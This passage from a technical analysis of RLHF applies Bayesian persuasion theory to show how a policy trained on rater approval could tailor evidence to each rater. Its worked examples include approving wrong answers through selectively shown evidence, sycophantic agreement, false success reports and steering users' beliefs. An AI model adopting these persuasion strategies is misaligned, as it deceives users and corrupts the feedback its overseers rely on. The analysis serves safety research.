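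| The policy infers the type | The prompt, the conversation so far and any stored memory of the user | A chatbot picks up a user's politics from the way she phrases a question |

One formula covers all three. Let $h$ stand for whatever the policy receives besides the prompt $x$, which could be nothing, a type, or a long conversation. Many different raters might be judging when the policy sees $x$ and $h$, and training can only reward an output for how well it does with them on average:

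$$\bar r(x,h,y) = \sum_u P(u\mid x,h)\, r(x,y,u)$$

The exact solution for the trained policy keeps its earlier form, with this average in place of the reward:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x,h) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x,h)\, e^{\,\bar r(x,h,y)/\lambda}$$

(In a conversation this describes the last reply, because earlier replies also affect what ends up in $h$.)

If the policy is given the rater's type, the sum has a single term and the policy optimises that rater's reward. If $h$ is empty and the prompt gives no information about the rater, the average runs over the whole pool, and the resulting policy is the same as one trained on a single averaged reward. Fitting a separate reward for each person then does not change how the policy treats different people.

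It may not even help the minority. In the earlier group, 70 per cent of raters prefer detailed answers and 30 per cent prefer short ones, with reward gaps of 2.2 and −2.2. The average gap is $0.7 \times 2.2 - 0.3 \times 2.2 = 0.88$, so at $\lambda = 0.2$ a blind policy gives the detailed response about 99 per cent of the time, compared with about 96 per cent under the pooled Bradley–Terry reward. To serve the minority better, the developer has to give the policy some information about who is asking, or change how the rewards are combined.

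A policy may still be able to infer things about the user after the user variable is removed from its input, because $P(u\mid x,h)$ can vary with the wording of the prompt. Stored memory can also reveal information about the user, even when the prompt is neutral. The question "Is this drug safe?" reveals little, but an assistant that also has notes on the user's past complaints about drug companies can predict fairly well how she will judge the answer.

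### Two raters who favour opposite evidence

Suppose the policy answers that a drug prevents migraine and can support this by quoting either the statistics from a trial or a doctor's account of her patients. The starting policy is equally likely to quote either. Half the raters give the answer a reward of +1 with the statistics and −1 with the doctor's account. The other half do the reverse.

For a blind policy, the two groups cancel. Each passage has an average reward of 0, so both get a weight of $e^0 = 1$ and the choice stays at 50/50. If the policy is told the type and $\lambda = 1$, the passage that the rater favours gets a weight of $e^{1} \approx 2.72$ and the other gets $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$. The policy then shows the favoured passage

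$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+e^{-1}} \approx 0.88$$

or 88 per cent of the time. The table shows how often each group sees the statistics.

| Policy | Raters who favour statistics | Raters who favour the doctor's account | All raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, $\lambda = 1$ | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Told the type, $\lambda = 1$ | 88% | 12% | 50% |
| Blind, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Told the type, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 98% | 2% | 50% |

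Weakening the drift penalty sharpens the tailoring but does not change the blind policy, because an average reward of zero stays zero whatever $\lambda$ is. The tailored policy still quotes statistics as often overall as the starting policy did, even though almost every rater now gets the evidence she likes. An audit that counts how often the model quotes statistics has to break the counts down by rater to detect the tailoring.

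The covariance result that Shapira and colleagues proved gives the same numbers. In full, the change in the frequency of a feature $g$ is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\, e^{r/\lambda}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\lambda}\big]}$$

where both terms are computed over the starting policy's outputs. Let $g$ be 1 if a response quotes the statistics and 0 if it does not. Under the averaged reward, the exponential weight is 1 for every response. A constant has zero covariance with anything, so the frequency cannot change. For a rater who favours statistics, at $\lambda = 1$, the covariance is 0.59 and the average weight is 1.54. The frequency therefore rises by 0.38, from 0.50 to 0.88. For a rater who favours the doctor's account, the covariance is −0.59 and the frequency falls by the same amount. The theorem holds for each prompt separately, so treating the rater's type as part of the prompt is enough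 to apply it here.

When the penalty is heavy, the change is, to first order, roughly the covariance of $g$ with the reward, divided by $\lambda$. In this example that covariance is 0.5, so even at $\lambda = 10$ a policy with access to the rater's type moves about five percentage points towards each rater's favourite. At least in the idealised solution, any amount of optimisation, however small, produces some tailoring.

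How much training changes a policy also depends on the policy's starting behaviour. Shapira and colleagues show that for a yes-or-no feature with starting frequency $p$, the change contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is close to zero if the starting policy nearly always does the same thing. They conclude that a policy confident enough in its knowledge would hardly be affected. But this protection weakens as optimisation gets stronger. If the starting policy quotes the statistics 95 per cent of the time, training at $\lambda = 1$ raises the share of doctor's accounts shown to the raters who favour them from 5 to 28 per cent. With stronger optimisation, at $\lambda = 0.2$, the share is over 99 per cent.

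A policy can behave this way without being certain of the rater's type. If it assigns a 75 per cent probability to the rater favouring statistics, the average reward is +0.5 for quoting the statistics and −0.5 for not quoting them, and at $\lambda = 1$ it quotes them 73 per cent of the time.

A developer can also lose the benefit of a blind policy after training. In best-of-$N$ selection, which Shapira and colleagues analyse alongside RLHF, the system draws $N$ responses from the policy and returns the one with the highest reward. If the developer scores four responses from the blind policy above with the current user's own reward, she gets her favourite passage unless all four quote the other one. She therefore gets it with probability $1 - 0.5^4$, or about 94 per cent of the time. The system tailors its evidence to her more closely than the policy that was told her type at $\lambda = 1$,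 even though the blind policy has no information about her.

### Annotators the policy never meets, and users who judge for themselves

A paid annotator usually judges responses to prompts that somebody else wrote. If the developer assigns prompts to annotators at random, the policy cannot infer anything about the rater from the prompt, whatever kind of reward model the developer uses. If the assignment is not random, and annotators with medical training handle all the medical prompts, for example, a policy can learn what that group approves of and apply it to medical questions. With user feedback, the rater also wrote the prompt, and perhaps the previous twenty messages, so the conversation can contain information about the rater.

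If annotators never converse with a blind policy, it can game them only in ways that work on average, because training rewards nothing else. But an annotator who writes her own prompts and chats with the model for several turns reveals as much about herself as a user would.

A blind policy is restricted to what works on average, but that still allows a lot of what economists call public persuasion. If 60 per cent of raters in the migraine example favour the statistics, the average rewards become +0.2 and −0.2, and at $\lambda = 0.2$ the policy quotes the statistics 88 per cent of the time, whoever the rater is. It has learned which evidence the majority prefers, whether or not the statistics are the better guide to the drug.

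Some weaknesses are also common to nearly all raters. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes limits that affect every user equally, such as being unable to see what a chatbot does behind the scenes, from vulnerabilities that only some users have. If a booking tool fails and the user cannot see the error, a false report of success will please almost any user, so a policy can learn to give one without knowing who the user is. The paper also cites work in which RLHF led models to mislead outside annotators on factual and coding questions. Encouraging a bad habit, however, pleases some users and puts off others, so the policy gains from telling them apart.

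Developers have good reasons to want user feedback. Williams and colleagues point out that it is free, fits developers' commercial interest in satisfied users and could make responses more personal. Most of it is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response, which doesn't suit the usual training on paired comparisons, so their experiments used a method designed for unpaired ratings.

A policy trained on user feedback can learn to tailor its answers even if the developer never fits a rater-conditioned reward model. Someone asking about a drug might write "What are the common side effects?" or "What are the drug companies hiding about this?" Different kinds of people send these two prompts, and they rate the answers they receive. An ordinary reward model $r(x,y)$ takes the prompt as input, so it learns a different average rating for an answer depending on the phrasing, and the policy learns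 to answer accordingly. One setting that Williams and colleagues built works this way, with a chatbot that infers users' political opinions from their questions.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the same overlap between prompt writer and rater makes the rewards and policies produced by RLHF more sycophantic. Raters may prefer responses that match their own beliefs. If they also wrote the prompt, it is likely to contain their misconceptions, and the reward model can learn to favour agreement with the prompt. Independent labellers need not share those misconceptions, which should weaken the effect. Shapira and colleagues did not test this by comparing the two ways of collecting labels.

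Their experiments do give some evidence that ordinary reward models favour agreement with a belief stated in the prompt. They took factual questions and added a cue from the user, either a wrong suggestion ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, agreement had the higher average score. In some of these cases the reward model may have failed to recognise the right answer. However, the share was slightly higher with the challenge, which puts more pressure on the model, suggesting that the cue itself has some influence.

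Shapira and colleagues then applied best-of-$N$ selection and found that agreement became more common on the prompts where the reward model had favoured it and less common on the others. The theory predicts this pattern if a stated belief is treated as the rater's type. The experiment measured agreement with the user, so it does not show whether optimisation would change the choice of quotations in the same way.

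### Rewarding a policy for learning the user's type

A policy can also ask questions to learn about the user. A talk at the machine-learning conference ICML presented this as the next step after methods like VPL, which summarise a user's history for the reward model. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes CURIO, a training method of this kind.

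The setup assumes that each user has a fixed type, which affects both her replies and the reward she would give. The policy does not see the type. In ordinary training, a reward model scores the conversation only once, at the end, which makes it hard to tell which early questions were useful. Some types are much more common, so a policy can do fairly well by treating everyone like the majority and never learn to do anything else.

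CURIO adds a reward after every turn. A separate language model, called the user model, reads the conversation so far and gives a probability for each type. Writing $b_t(u^*)$ for the probability it gives to the user's true type $u^*$ after turn $t$, the simplest version of the bonus is

$$b_{t+1}(u^*) - b_t(u^*)$$

Suppose there are two types of student, one who learns best from stories and one who prefers hands-on activities. The user model starts by giving each type a probability of 0.5. If the policy asks how the student likes to learn, and her reply raises the probability of her true type to 0.9, the policy earns a bonus of 0.4. A second question that leaves the probability at 0.9 earns nothing. Another version of the bonus uses the change in log probability.

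The researchers chose to reward the change in the probability at each turn. When they rewarded its level instead, the policy could collect the same bonus repeatedly, and it learned to drag conversations out. They also cite a theorem on potential-based reward shaping, which says that adding the change in some function of the belief leaves the best policy unchanged. They hypothesise that the bonus may make that policy easier to learn. But the theorem requires the function to end at the same value in every conversation. In a conversation that stops after a few turns, the bonuses add up (ignoring discounting) to the final probability minus the initial one, so a policy can earn more by identifying the type even if that information doesn't help it earn the main reward.

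Wan and colleagues tested the method in two settings, with language models playing the users. In the first, the policy acted as a health adviser and had to recommend an exercise strategy at the end of a conversation. Each simulated user had 20 attributes, such as age, job and physical limitations, and a fixed rule determined the right strategy from five of them. The policy was rewarded only if its recommendation matched. Before reinforcement learning, it succeeded 54 per cent of the time. Ordinary multi-turn RLHF raised this to 68.5 per cent, and CURIO raised it to up to 87.5 per cent. Wan and colleagues suspect that the policy trained with ordinary RLHF memorised links between superficial details and strategies, which failed with new users, while the policy trained with CURIO learned which questions to ask.

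The second setting was a lesson in which the student preferred one of two learning styles. The main reward model scored the quality of the conversation without taking the student's style into account. Another language model, Gemini, compared conversations from different policies. It judged the CURIO policy with the simple bonus more personalised than the ordinary policy in about 75 per cent of comparisons, but preferred the ordinary policy on overall quality in about 60 per cent. The policy with the logarithmic bonus did better, winning 74 per cent of comparisons on personalisation and 57.5 per cent on quality. The policy with the simple bonus learned to ask about the student's preference on the first turn.

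Some policies scored well without serving the student. The ordinary policy settled on a "role-playing video" style that matched neither type of student but got a high score from the main reward model. This is to be expected when the reward has no information about the student, since a single style only has to do well on average.

A different failure appeared when Wan and colleagues rewarded the user model's certainty without checking it against the student's true type. The policy did very well with one type of student and badly with the other. In one conversation, the teacher insisted on hands-on activities even though the student had said she preferred stories. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior", meaning that the policy steered the user model towards one type instead of finding out which type was right. Using the true label largely solves the problem in simulation, where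 the label is known. Developers don't have this label for real users and would have to rely on a substitute, such as users' descriptions of themselves.

Assuming that a rater's type is fixed is also less safe for beliefs than for learning styles. Her prior is part of her type, and a conversation can change it before the policy presents any formal evidence. A policy rewarded for her approval at the end of the conversation could then gain by making a sceptical rater more credulous, as well as by detecting her scepticism.

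Neither test rewarded the policy for misleading anyone. A user with bad knees needs a different exercise plan, and learning about her helps the policy find the right one. The results are good evidence that training can teach a policy to identify simulated users by asking questions, in settings where a few attributes matter and users answer honestly. They do not show what a policy would do with the information if approval depended on which evidence it chose to present. The bonus rewards only identifying the user's type, so a question about how much a user trusts drug trials could receive the same bonus whether the policy then explained the trials more clearly or quoted only the passages she would find convincing.

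## One evidence rule for all raters or one for each

Conditioning on the rater's identity helps a policy only if it yields approvals that a single evidence rule for all raters could not. How much the policy gains, and which raters are worse off as a result, depends on how far the raters' priors differ.

### Public and private persuasion

Economists distinguish between private and public persuasion when one sender tries to persuade several receivers. Dughmi and Xu (2016), in *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities*, define both through the sender's signalling scheme, a possibly random rule that turns the state of the world into one signal for each receiver. The sender commits to the scheme in advance, as with a single receiver. The scheme can send different signals to different receivers in private persuasion, but must send them all the same signal in public persuasion.

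When an answer comes with supporting evidence, public persuasion means that one evidence rule applies to all raters and they all see the same evidence, while private persuasion allows a different rule for each rater.

A sender with private signals can always choose to send everybody the same one, so its best private scheme is at least as good as its best public scheme. When the payoff is a sum of separate approvals, it is also easy to see where any advantage comes from. If rater $i$'s approval is worth $w_i$ to the policy, the expected payoff is

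$$\sum_i w_i\,P(\text{rater } i \text{ approves})$$

Total approval across raters is a natural objective for training on human feedback, since each rating normally adds its own reward. With private evidence, a rater's decision depends only on her own rule, so the policy can maximise each term of the sum separately with the single-rater formula $q = p/(1-p)$. With public evidence, the policy must use one rule for all raters. No rater approves more often under that rule than under the one that maximises her own approval rate, so the public total equals the private total only if a single rule maximises every rater's approval rate.

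Arieli and Babichenko (2019), in *Private Bayesian persuasion*, studied this model with a sender who wants a group of people to adopt a product. They give a necessary and sufficient condition for public signals to be optimal, and work out the best private scheme for several kinds of payoff. If each adopter is worth more when others adopt too, the sender should make its favourable recommendations coincide as often as possible. With a plain sum of approvals, coincidence has no value. (Payoffs that depend on a vote are different.)

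In one of Dughmi and Xu's examples, the best private scheme beats the best public one by a polynomial factor, so the advantage has no fixed limit as the problem grows. They also prove that it is NP-hard to find even an approximately best public scheme, including when the payoff is a simple sum. The private problem is easier for such payoffs because it splits into one small problem per receiver. These results allow for many possible states, but when an answer can only be right or wrong, the public problem is simple enough to solve by hand.

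### Different priors, same evidence

Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, study a sender and a single receiver who openly disagree about the state before any evidence arrives. The receiver knows the sender's rule, and the two agree on how likely each piece of evidence would be in each state. Alonso and Câmara prove that, given the two priors, one person's posterior completely determines the other's, whatever rule the sender chose. With two states, the result takes a simple form. If A and B start with priors $p_A$ and $p_B$, see the same evidence and end with posteriors $m_A$ and $m_B$, then

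$$\frac{m_B/(1-m_B)}{m_A/(1-m_A)} = \frac{p_B/(1-p_B)}{p_A/(1-p_A)}$$

If two people see the same evidence and agree on how the policy produces it, the evidence multiplies both people's odds by the same factor, so the ratio between their odds doesn't change. The theorem is about a sender and a receiver, but the algebra works for any two people who meet these conditions.

If two raters have priors of 0.2 and 0.4 and both approve at a posterior of 0.5, evidence that brings the first to 0.5 brings the second to 0.73, and evidence that brings the second to 0.5 leaves the first at 0.27. A policy wins the most approvals from a rater by leaving her exactly at her threshold, and no shared evidence can do this for both raters. Private evidence removes the constraint because the two raters then respond to different evidence.

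Alonso and Câmara also show how a disagreement about the state changes the sender's incentives. They rewrite the problem as one where the sender shares the receiver's prior, but its payoff in each state is multiplied by the sender's probability for that state divided by the receiver's. Suppose 30 per cent of the policy's answers are right. For a rater with a prior of 0.2, the policy's payoff from approval is multiplied by $0.3/0.2 = 1.5$ when the answer is right and by $0.7/0.8 = 0.875$ when it is wrong. For a rater with a prior of 0.4, the weights are 0.75 and 1.17, so the policy has the same incentives as a sender who shares her beliefs and gets a higher payoff when she approves a wrong answer than when she approves a right one.

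### A pool that is half sceptical and half credulous

Now suppose that half the raters in a pool are of the sceptical type, with a prior of 0.2, and half are of the more credulous type, with a prior of 0.4. All of them approve an answer when their posterior reaches 1/2, so even the credulous raters would reject an answer that came without evidence. Suppose also that 30 per cent of answers are right.

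With private rules, the policy always shows convincing evidence for right answers. It also shows sceptics convincing evidence for a quarter of its wrong answers ($q = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25$), and credulous raters for two thirds of them ($q = 0.4/0.6 = 2/3$). Sceptics therefore approve $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.25 = 47.5$ per cent of answers and credulous raters approve $0.3 + 0.7 \times 2/3 = 76.7$ per cent. The mean approval rate is 62.1 per cent.

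Sorting evidence by whom it persuades helps to find the best public rule. Strong evidence here is at least four times as likely for a right answer as for a wrong one, and it persuades every rater. Weak evidence has a ratio of at least 1.5 but less than 4, and it persuades only credulous raters. Evidence with a ratio below 1.5 persuades nobody, and no evidence persuades only sceptics. There may be many grades of strong evidence, but merging them into one changes nobody's decision, because mixing evidence with ratios of at least four gives a ratio of at least four. Weak evidence can be merged in the same way.

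Let $x_1$ and $y_1$ be the shares of right and wrong answers that come with strong evidence, and let $x_2$ and $y_2$ be the shares that come with weak evidence. Strong evidence wins the whole pool and weak evidence wins half of it, so the policy solves a small linear programme with non-negative variables:

$$\max\;\; 0.3x_1 + 0.7y_1 + \tfrac12\big(0.3x_2 + 0.7y_2\big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad y_1 \le \tfrac14 x_1, \qquad y_2 \le \tfrac23 x_2, \qquad x_1 + x_2 \le 1$$

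The first two constraints keep strong and weak evidence persuasive, and the third reflects the fact that each right answer comes with only one display of evidence. Raising $y_1$ and $y_2$ always brings in more approvals, so the policy pushes both to their limits. Mean approval then becomes

$$0.475\,x_1 + 0.383\,x_2$$

This is at most $0.475(x_1 + x_2)$, which is at most 0.475. The policy reaches 0.475 by giving every right answer strong evidence, so the best public rule is $q = 0.25$, with mean approval of 47.5 per cent. This agrees with Kamenica's general point that a sender who shows everybody the same signal needs no more distinct signals than there are states. Two signals are enough here, one with convincing evidence and one with none.

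| | One public rule | A private rule for each type |
|---|---|---|
| Answers approved by sceptics | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Answers approved by credulous raters | 47.5% | 76.7% |
| Mean approval | 47.5% | 62.1% |
| Answers judged correctly by sceptics | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Answers judged correctly by credulous raters | 82.5% | 53.3% |

Tailoring raises mean approval by 14.6 percentage points, entirely because credulous raters approve more wrong answers. Out of 1,000 answers, they approve all 300 right ones with either the public rule or private rules, but the number of wrong ones they approve rises from 175 with the public rule to 467 with private rules.

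The public rule had protected the credulous raters. Weaker evidence would have satisfied them, but the policy would have had to show it to the sceptics too, who would have rejected everything. Once the policy can choose evidence for each group separately, the sceptics' standards no longer protect the credulous raters. Credulous raters now judge 53.3 per cent of answers correctly, but they would be right 70 per cent of the time if they rejected every answer unread. They cannot notice this from their own beliefs, because with a prior of 0.4 they expect to be right 60 per cent of the time whether they read the evidence or reject everything.

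The same approvals could come from raters who all have the correct prior of 0.3 but differ in strictness. A rater who approves at a posterior of 0.63 needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, and one who approves at 0.39 needs a ratio of 1.5. The example therefore fits the models of Arieli and Babichenko and of Dughmi and Xu, in which receivers share a prior and differ in their payoffs.

The harm is different in this version, though. It makes sense for a rater to approve at 0.39 if missing a right answer is about one and a half times as bad for her as approving a wrong one. Tailoring takes away everything she gained from the public evidence, but leaves her no worse off than if she had rejected everything. It leaves a rater with an inflated prior worse off than that. Approval data alone cannot separate priors from strictness, so a developer could not tell from the fitted user variable which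 harm tailoring was doing.

Private persuasion also relies on raters not comparing what they saw. *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang, 2024) studies a case between public and private persuasion, where signals meant for one receiver may leak to others. One of its requirements is that a scheme stays persuasive when each receiver sees at most $k$ leaked signals, and it measures how much utility the sender loses as a result.

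In the half-and-half pool, a single leak of a sceptic's evidence can remove the policy's advantage with a credulous rater. Suppose the policy arranges its evidence so that every wrong answer that persuades the sceptics also persuades the credulous raters. Then 25 per cent of wrong answers fool both groups and another 42 per cent fool only the credulous. A credulous rater who understands the scheme and can see a sceptic's evidence knows that an answer is wrong whenever the sceptic received no convincing evidence. She again approves 47.5 per cent of answers, as under the public rule.

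### When credulous raters are a large majority

The protection depends on the make-up of the pool. If a share $c$ of raters are credulous, weak evidence wins that share instead of half, and mean approval in the linear programme becomes

$$0.475\,x_1 + 0.767\,c\,x_2$$

Strong evidence remains the better choice until $0.767c$ exceeds 0.475, at $c \approx 0.62$. Above that point, the best public rule switches to $q = 2/3$, and the sceptics reject everything. The switch is abrupt because a mixture of strong and weak evidence is never better than both extremes.

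A shop that has to charge everyone the same price faces the same decision. It can set a low price that everybody will pay or a high price that only the keenest customers will pay. If it knew the most each customer would pay, it would charge each of them that amount, which is the equivalent of what the policy does when each rater has a private rule.

In a pool that is 70 per cent credulous, tailoring has a very different effect:

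| | One public rule ($q = 2/3$) | A private rule for each type |
|---|---|---|
| Answers approved by sceptics | 0% | 47.5% |
| Answers approved by credulous raters | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| Mean approval | 53.7% | 67.9% |
| Answers judged correctly by sceptics | 70.0% | 82.5% |
| Answers judged correctly by credulous raters | 53.3% | 53.3% |

Tailoring now gives the sceptics better evidence. It is four times as likely for a right answer as for a wrong one, whereas the public evidence was only 1.5 times as likely, too weak to be useful to them. Nothing changes for the credulous raters, who were already getting the weak evidence. The policy gains 14.3 points of mean approval without making any rater worse off. The sceptics do better because they underestimate the policy. By their own prior of 0.2, they would expect to be right 80 per cent of the time under either arrangement.

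Whether tailored evidence harms people therefore depends on what they would have received without it. Private rules can help a minority whom the majority's evidence does not convince, but they can hurt raters who benefit from other people's scepticism.

The size of the group of sceptics needed to protect the other raters depends on how sceptical the group is. The next table varies the sceptics' prior while keeping the credulous raters' prior at 0.4 and the policy's accuracy at 30 per cent.

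| Sceptics' prior | Highest $q$ that persuades them | Smallest share of the pool at which the public rule still serves them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 51% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 38% |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 22% |

A policy would have to be nearly honest to persuade very sceptical raters, but they affect its behaviour only if they are a majority. Mildly sceptical raters affect it even when they are few, but the evidence rule needed to persuade them allows more misleading evidence.

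The policy's accuracy also matters. In the half-and-half pool, with priors of 0.2 and 0.4, a policy that is right less than one time in seven does better to abandon the sceptics, because so much of its approval has to come from wrong answers. A policy that is right 90 per cent of the time has few wrong answers to pass off as right, so if the raters' priors stay the same, tailoring raises its mean approval only from 92.5 to 94.6 per cent.

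### Guessing the rater's type

The private rules above assume that the policy identifies each rater's type with certainty. In practice it has to infer the type from the prompt, the conversation or stored notes. Suppose that in the half-and-half pool it infers correctly with probability $a$ for each type of rater, and that raters can see how strong a piece of evidence is.

When the policy guesses "sceptical", strong evidence is the better choice, because it persuades the rater even if the guess is wrong. When it guesses "credulous", it can still use strong evidence and win approval for 47.5 per cent of answers, or it can switch to $q = 2/3$, which wins 76.7 per cent if the guess is right and nothing if it is wrong, so $0.767a$ on average. Tailoring therefore wins more approval only if $a$ exceeds 0.62. This threshold is the same as in the previous section because a share $a$ of the raters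 guessed to be credulous really are, so the choice is the same as before but in a smaller pool.

Above the threshold, mean approval is

$$\tfrac12(0.475) + \tfrac12(0.767\,a)$$

At $a = 0.8$ this comes to 54.4 per cent, a little under half of the gain from knowing each rater's type with certainty. Some sceptics are now worse off too, because the policy gives one in five of them evidence meant for credulous raters. Those sceptics reject every answer, so sceptics as a group approve only 38 per cent of answers. The credulous raters whom the policy mistakes for sceptics benefit from the error, since they keep the protection of strong evidence.

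The threshold depends on raters being able to see how strong the evidence is. A rater who judges only by how often convincing evidence has accompanied right answers in the past does not see what the policy guessed about her in a particular case. She reacts to the average reliability of everything she has been shown, and the policy can use this to make up for its mistakes.

At $a = 0.8$, for example, the policy could set $q$ at 0.11 when it guesses "sceptical" and at 0.81 when it guesses "credulous". A sceptic then sees convincing evidence for $0.8 \times 0.11 + 0.2 \times 0.81$, or 25 per cent, of wrong answers, and a credulous rater sees it for two thirds. Each figure is exactly that rater's limit, so both approve whenever they see convincing evidence, and the policy does as well as it would if it knew each rater's type for certain.

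| Accuracy of the guess | Mean approval if raters can see how strong the evidence is | Mean approval the policy can reach if raters go by average reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| 60% | 47.5% | 51.9% |
| 70% | 50.6% | 59.2% |
| 80% | 54.4% | 62.1% |
| 100% | 62.1% | 62.1% |

In the last column there is no threshold, and any guess better than chance increases approvals. Real raters probably fall between the two cases. They can judge some of a quotation's strength by reading it, but they can learn only from experience how often the policy finds equally good quotations for wrong answers. The 62 per cent threshold is therefore better read as specific to raters who assess each piece of evidence well than as a general safety margin.

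### Ratings on a scale

The switches in these examples are sharp partly because approval is all or nothing. If a rater instead gives a score, or approves with a probability that rises smoothly with her confidence, the policy learns a different kind of tailoring.

In the simplest case, each rater's average score equals her posterior. A sceptic with a prior of 0.2 gives an average of 0.2 if she sees no useful evidence and 0.3 if the evidence always reveals the truth, since 30 per cent of answers are right. A credulous rater with a prior of 0.4 gives 0.4 without evidence and 0.3 with complete honesty. Alonso and Câmara's results for "skeptics" and "believers" imply that, with two states, no partly informative rule earns the policy a higher average from either type. Its best private rules are therefore complete honesty for the sceptics and no information for the credulous, for a mean of 0.35.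 The best single rule for the half-and-half pool reaches only about 0.304. Tailoring again raises the policy's average score by leaving credulous raters less informed, although misleading the sceptics no longer helps in this case.

With three or more states, informative evidence can sometimes raise the score of someone who is already too optimistic. In Alonso and Câmara's example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a project whose benefit is 1, 1.5 or 2. His effort equals the benefit he expects. He gives the three values probabilities of 10, 40 and 50 per cent, so his initial effort is 1.7. The politician gives them probabilities of 85, 10 and 5 per cent, so she expects that revealing the true benefit would reduce his effort to 1.1 on average.

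She can do better by running a test that reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, his effort falls to 1.5. If it is not, he puts more weight on 1 and 2, and because he thinks 2 is much more likely than 1, his effort rises to 1.83. She thinks this second result is 90 per cent likely, so she expects an average effort of 1.8. Alonso and Câmara prove that with at least three states, some experiment of this sort helps the sender for almost every pair of priors. Their proof assumes that the receiver's action depends only on his expectation of the state and that the sender's payoff changes smoothly with that action.

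A policy could use the same method on a rater who overrates its answers. Even if it predicts that an answer will turn out poor, it could raise her score by showing her true evidence that rules out only a middling result. Because she is optimistic, she would then think a good result more likely than a poor one.

### Priors the policy does not know

If raters approve or reject outright, overestimating a rater's prior loses far more approval than underestimating it. Suppose her prior is 0.2. If the policy estimates it at 0.21, it sets $q$ at 0.27 instead of 0.25, and she rejects everything. If it estimates 0.19, it loses only about one percentage point of approval. A policy that is unsure about a rater therefore has a strong reason to treat her as more sceptical than she probably is.

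How far a blind policy should go depends on how it handles its uncertainty about the rater's prior. One approach is to average over the possible priors. Alonso and Câmara extend their model to a sender who knows only the distribution of the receiver's prior and chooses the single rule with the best average result. A blind policy whose rater is drawn at random from a pool faces the same problem, so the results for the pool also apply here. In particular, a policy that averages will stop trying to persuade sceptics if it puts the probability that the rater is credulous at 62 per cent or more.

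The other approach is to plan for the worst case. Kosterina (2022), in *Persuasion with unknown beliefs*, models a sender who knows only the minimum probability the receiver's prior gives each state, and who picks the rule that does best against the least favourable prior allowed. When answers can only be right or wrong, that prior is the most sceptical one. With only a lower bound of 0.2 on priors, the policy sets $q$ at 0.25 for every rater, even when 70 per cent of the pool is credulous. This protects credulous raters in cases where averaging would not.

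Kosterina proves that a receiver strictly prefers a sender who does not know her prior beliefs to one who knows them perfectly, and suggests that prosecutors should perhaps get only limited information about the judge who will hear a case. The credulous raters fit this pattern, since by their own prior they expect to be right 85 per cent of the time under the cautious rule and 60 per cent under the rule a fully informed policy would choose.

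But the theorem compares an ignorant sender with a perfectly informed one, so it does not imply that more ignorance always helps. Kosterina finds that making an already ignorant sender more ignorant can harm both the receiver and the sender.

One reason is that an uncertain sender hedges when there are many states. A first draft of the work, Kosterina (2017), in *Persuasion with Unknown Beliefs*, gives a formula for a slightly different kind of ignorance. Suppose answers vary in quality from 0.1 to 1, and a rater approves when she expects a quality of at least 0.5. The policy knows only that she gives at least a 30 per cent probability to a quality of 0.9 or more. For an answer of quality $\omega$ below 0.5, the formula says to show convincing evidence with probability

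$$\min\left\{\frac{0.3\,(0.9-0.5)}{0.7\,(0.5-\omega)},\;1\right\}$$

This is 86 per cent for an answer of quality 0.3 and still 43 per cent for an answer of quality 0.1. A policy that had access to the rater's prior and shared it would instead show convincing evidence for every answer above a cut-off and none for the worst answers. With hedging, some of the very worst answers win approval. If there are only two states and the threshold is halfway between them, the formula reduces to $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the lowest prior the policy allows for.

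The draft also shows that the rule for persuading one receiver with an unknown prior is the same as the rule for persuading every member of a large group that includes every possible prior. A developer who wanted a single rule acceptable to even the most sceptical rater in a varied pool would therefore end up with the same rule as a policy optimised for the worst case.

### Learning a returning user's prior

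A policy that answers the same user repeatedly can learn her type from her reactions. Suppose a new user is equally likely to be sceptical or credulous, with the same priors as before, and the policy stores her response. It could test her with the weaker rule, $q = 2/3$, on its first answer. If convincing evidence appears, which happens 76.7 per cent of the time, a credulous user approves the answer and a sceptical user rejects it.

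The test lowers expected approval on the first answer from 47.5 to 38.3 per cent. If it reveals her type, expected approval on the second answer rises to 62.1 per cent. If no convincing evidence appears, the policy can return to the safe rule, with expected approval of 47.5 per cent. Over both answers, the expected number of approvals is 0.970 with the test and 0.950 without it. Over ten answers, a policy that keeps testing until her type is revealed has an expected approval rate of about 59 per cent, close to the 62.1 per cent it would have if her type were given from the start.

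Training would reward such a test only if it counted approvals over the whole series of answers, or if developers added a separate bonus for learning about the user, as Wan and colleagues did. Without that bonus, training on one answer at a time would not reward a policy for giving up approval now to get information it could use later.

The calculation also assumes that users react honestly to each answer. A credulous user who understood the test would have a reason to reject the weak evidence, since the policy would classify her as a sceptic and show her strong evidence from then on. By her own estimate, she would lose nothing by rejecting it, because the weak evidence leaves her at a posterior of exactly 1/2, where she is indifferent between approving and rejecting.

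## Choosing different true quotations for different raters

The private rules in the previous section let the policy attach convincing evidence to wrong answers, wherever that evidence came from. One safeguard is to check every quotation against its source and reject any answer that contains an invented or altered one. A program can do this with little compute by searching the document for the exact words. Even with this check, the policy can still show different true quotations to different raters.

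Economists call this setting persuasion with verifiable information. The sender may omit facts but may not state anything false. The earliest results suggested that this restriction is enough for the whole truth to be revealed.

### Silence as bad news

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. He can report or conceal each one but cannot misreport it, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration. His report may be vague as long as it is true. The better the buyer thinks the product is, the more of it she buys and the more commission he earns. Milgrom, who credits the argument to Sanford Grossman, proves that the salesman ends up disclosing everything relevant to her decision.

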